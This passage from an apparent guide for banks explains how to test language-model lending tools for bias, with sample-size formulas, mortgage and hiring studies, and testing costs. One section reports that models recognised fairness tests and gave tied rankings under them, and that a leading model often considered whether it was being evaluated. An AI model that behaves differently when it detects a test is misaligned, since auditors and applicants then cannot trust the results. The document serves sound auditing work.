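Pairs need far fewer files than a comparison of two separate groups. Suppose a bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points in approval rates, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two separate groups, the number of files it needs is roughly:

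files per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ gap²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. If both rates are about 50%, the bank needs 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02², or about 9,800 files per group. For matched pairs the formula is:

pairs = 7.85 × (share of pairs that differ − gap²) ÷ gap²

If the model decides differently in 5% of pairs, the bank needs 7.85 × (0.05 − 0.0004) ÷ 0.0004, or about 970 pairs. Pairing reduces the number needed because each application is compared with itself, so differences in income and debts between applicants no longer add noise to the result. Only the pairs with different decisions count towards the gap. With a 2-point gap, about 34 of the 970 pairs would favour one group and about 15 the other, whereas an unbiased model would split them roughly equally.

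The bank loses some of this advantage if the model answers partly at random. If the answers differ in 20% of pairs, mostly by chance, the bank needs about 3,900 pairs. It can reduce the randomness by changing the model's settings, but it should then use the same settings with customers.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used many more pairs, testing each model on 24,024 pairs of CVs from Black and white applicants. If the two CVs received different outcomes in 5% of pairs, a sample that large would probably be enough to detect a gap of just 0.4 percentage points between the groups.

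Matched pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex can't detect indirect effects, such as a penalty for part-time work that falls mainly on women. The bank still has to compare the results of real male and female applicants to find those effects.

### Experiments with loan applications

Researchers began running such tests on mortgages soon after language models became widely available. In an early study, Bowen and others created 6,000 applications from 1,000 real ones by varying the applicant's race and credit score, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They found measurable racial gaps, as Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Hidden in the Reasons*. Cook and Kazinnik later found gaps larger than the historical ones among simulated applicants who were identical except for race. Both studies stated the applicant's race outright, which a lender is unlikely to do.

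Agarwal and colleagues varied the neighbourhood instead. They took 8,373 real applications that US lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They submitted each one twice, once with figures for its own area and once with figures for a mostly white area in the same city region with a similar relative income. They kept the applicant's own finances the same.

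Three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often in most of the comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority area. An applicant given more reasons may think she has more to fix before reapplying, so a bank should check its refusal notices as well as its approval rates.

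The researchers also added instructions to be fair, including one to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up. The instructions didn't reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

The results are weak evidence about the models a large bank would now rent, because all four models tested were small enough to run on a single graphics chip. The prompt also stated the percentage of minority residents, which a bank could leave out. Real lenders had refused every application in the test, so the refusal rates wouldn't apply to applicants in general.

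In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five much stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models to rate, accept or rank applicants in made-up loan, job and medical cases, changing only the applicant's name. Across more than 40,000 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. When the models ranked applicants, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as belonging to any group did.

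This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the mortgage study, because the models were different and a name is a weaker signal than a stated percentage of minority residents. There were only 12 basic loan applications, and the ranking test for loans wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a small penalty. A bank that wants to know whether its tool treats applicants alike still has to test it with its own files.

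### Tests that models recognise

Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what the requests were for. When several applicants were identical except for a name or a minor detail, the models' answers identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without any hint. The models also ranked all such applicants equally. When the researchers also varied the quality of the applications, the answers mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

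The models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby, and the instructions allowed ties, so the equal rankings don't prove that the models were hiding a bias. But a test that always produces a tie can't show how the model treats real applicants. The problem extends beyond fairness tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a leading model often considered whether it was in an evaluation.

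A bank can make its tests harder to spot by submitting the two versions of a file on different days, in separate sessions, among ordinary applications. It should label both versions as tests in its own records so that it doesn't lend money to an invented applicant.

### Testing the model once or testing every use

Testing every application is expensive, so it is tempting to test the underlying model once and share the result. The two approaches find different faults:

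| Fault | Test of the model | Test of the application |
|---|---|---|
| The model summarises Malay files badly | Yes | Yes, if the test includes Malay files |
| The search skips scanned pages | No | Yes |
| The prompt sets a word limit that squeezes out important facts | No | Yes |
| Officers no longer open the files | No | Only if the test includes officers |
| Staff use the tool for an unlisted task | No | No |

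Suppose 20 banks rent the same model and each has four high-risk uses. If every use takes 100 hours to test, the banks spend 8,000 hours in total. A shared test of the model's general abilities, such as handling Malay or long documents, takes 400 hours and saves 30 hours on each use. This reduces the total by a quarter, to 6,000 hours. The saving is worthwhile, but most of the work remains because the banks' prompts, documents and staff differ.

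Both kinds of test go out of date. A result applies to one version of the model with one prompt and one set of search settings, so the bank needs to record all three with the score. Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording their instructions made no detectable difference to how the models rated job applicants of different races, but Agarwal and colleagues found that added instructions could change the gaps considerably. So a bank can't assume that a small edit to a prompt is harmless. It can rerun a few hundred files after each edit and run the full test only for new model versions.

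The Association of Banks in Singapore suggests balancing controls on a coding assistant as a whole with extra restrictions on its high-risk uses. The same approach could work for testing. A bank that receives many Malay documents can reject a model that does badly on them in a shared test, without spending 100 hours on its own test. If the model does well, the bank still has to find out whether its search skips scanned pages.
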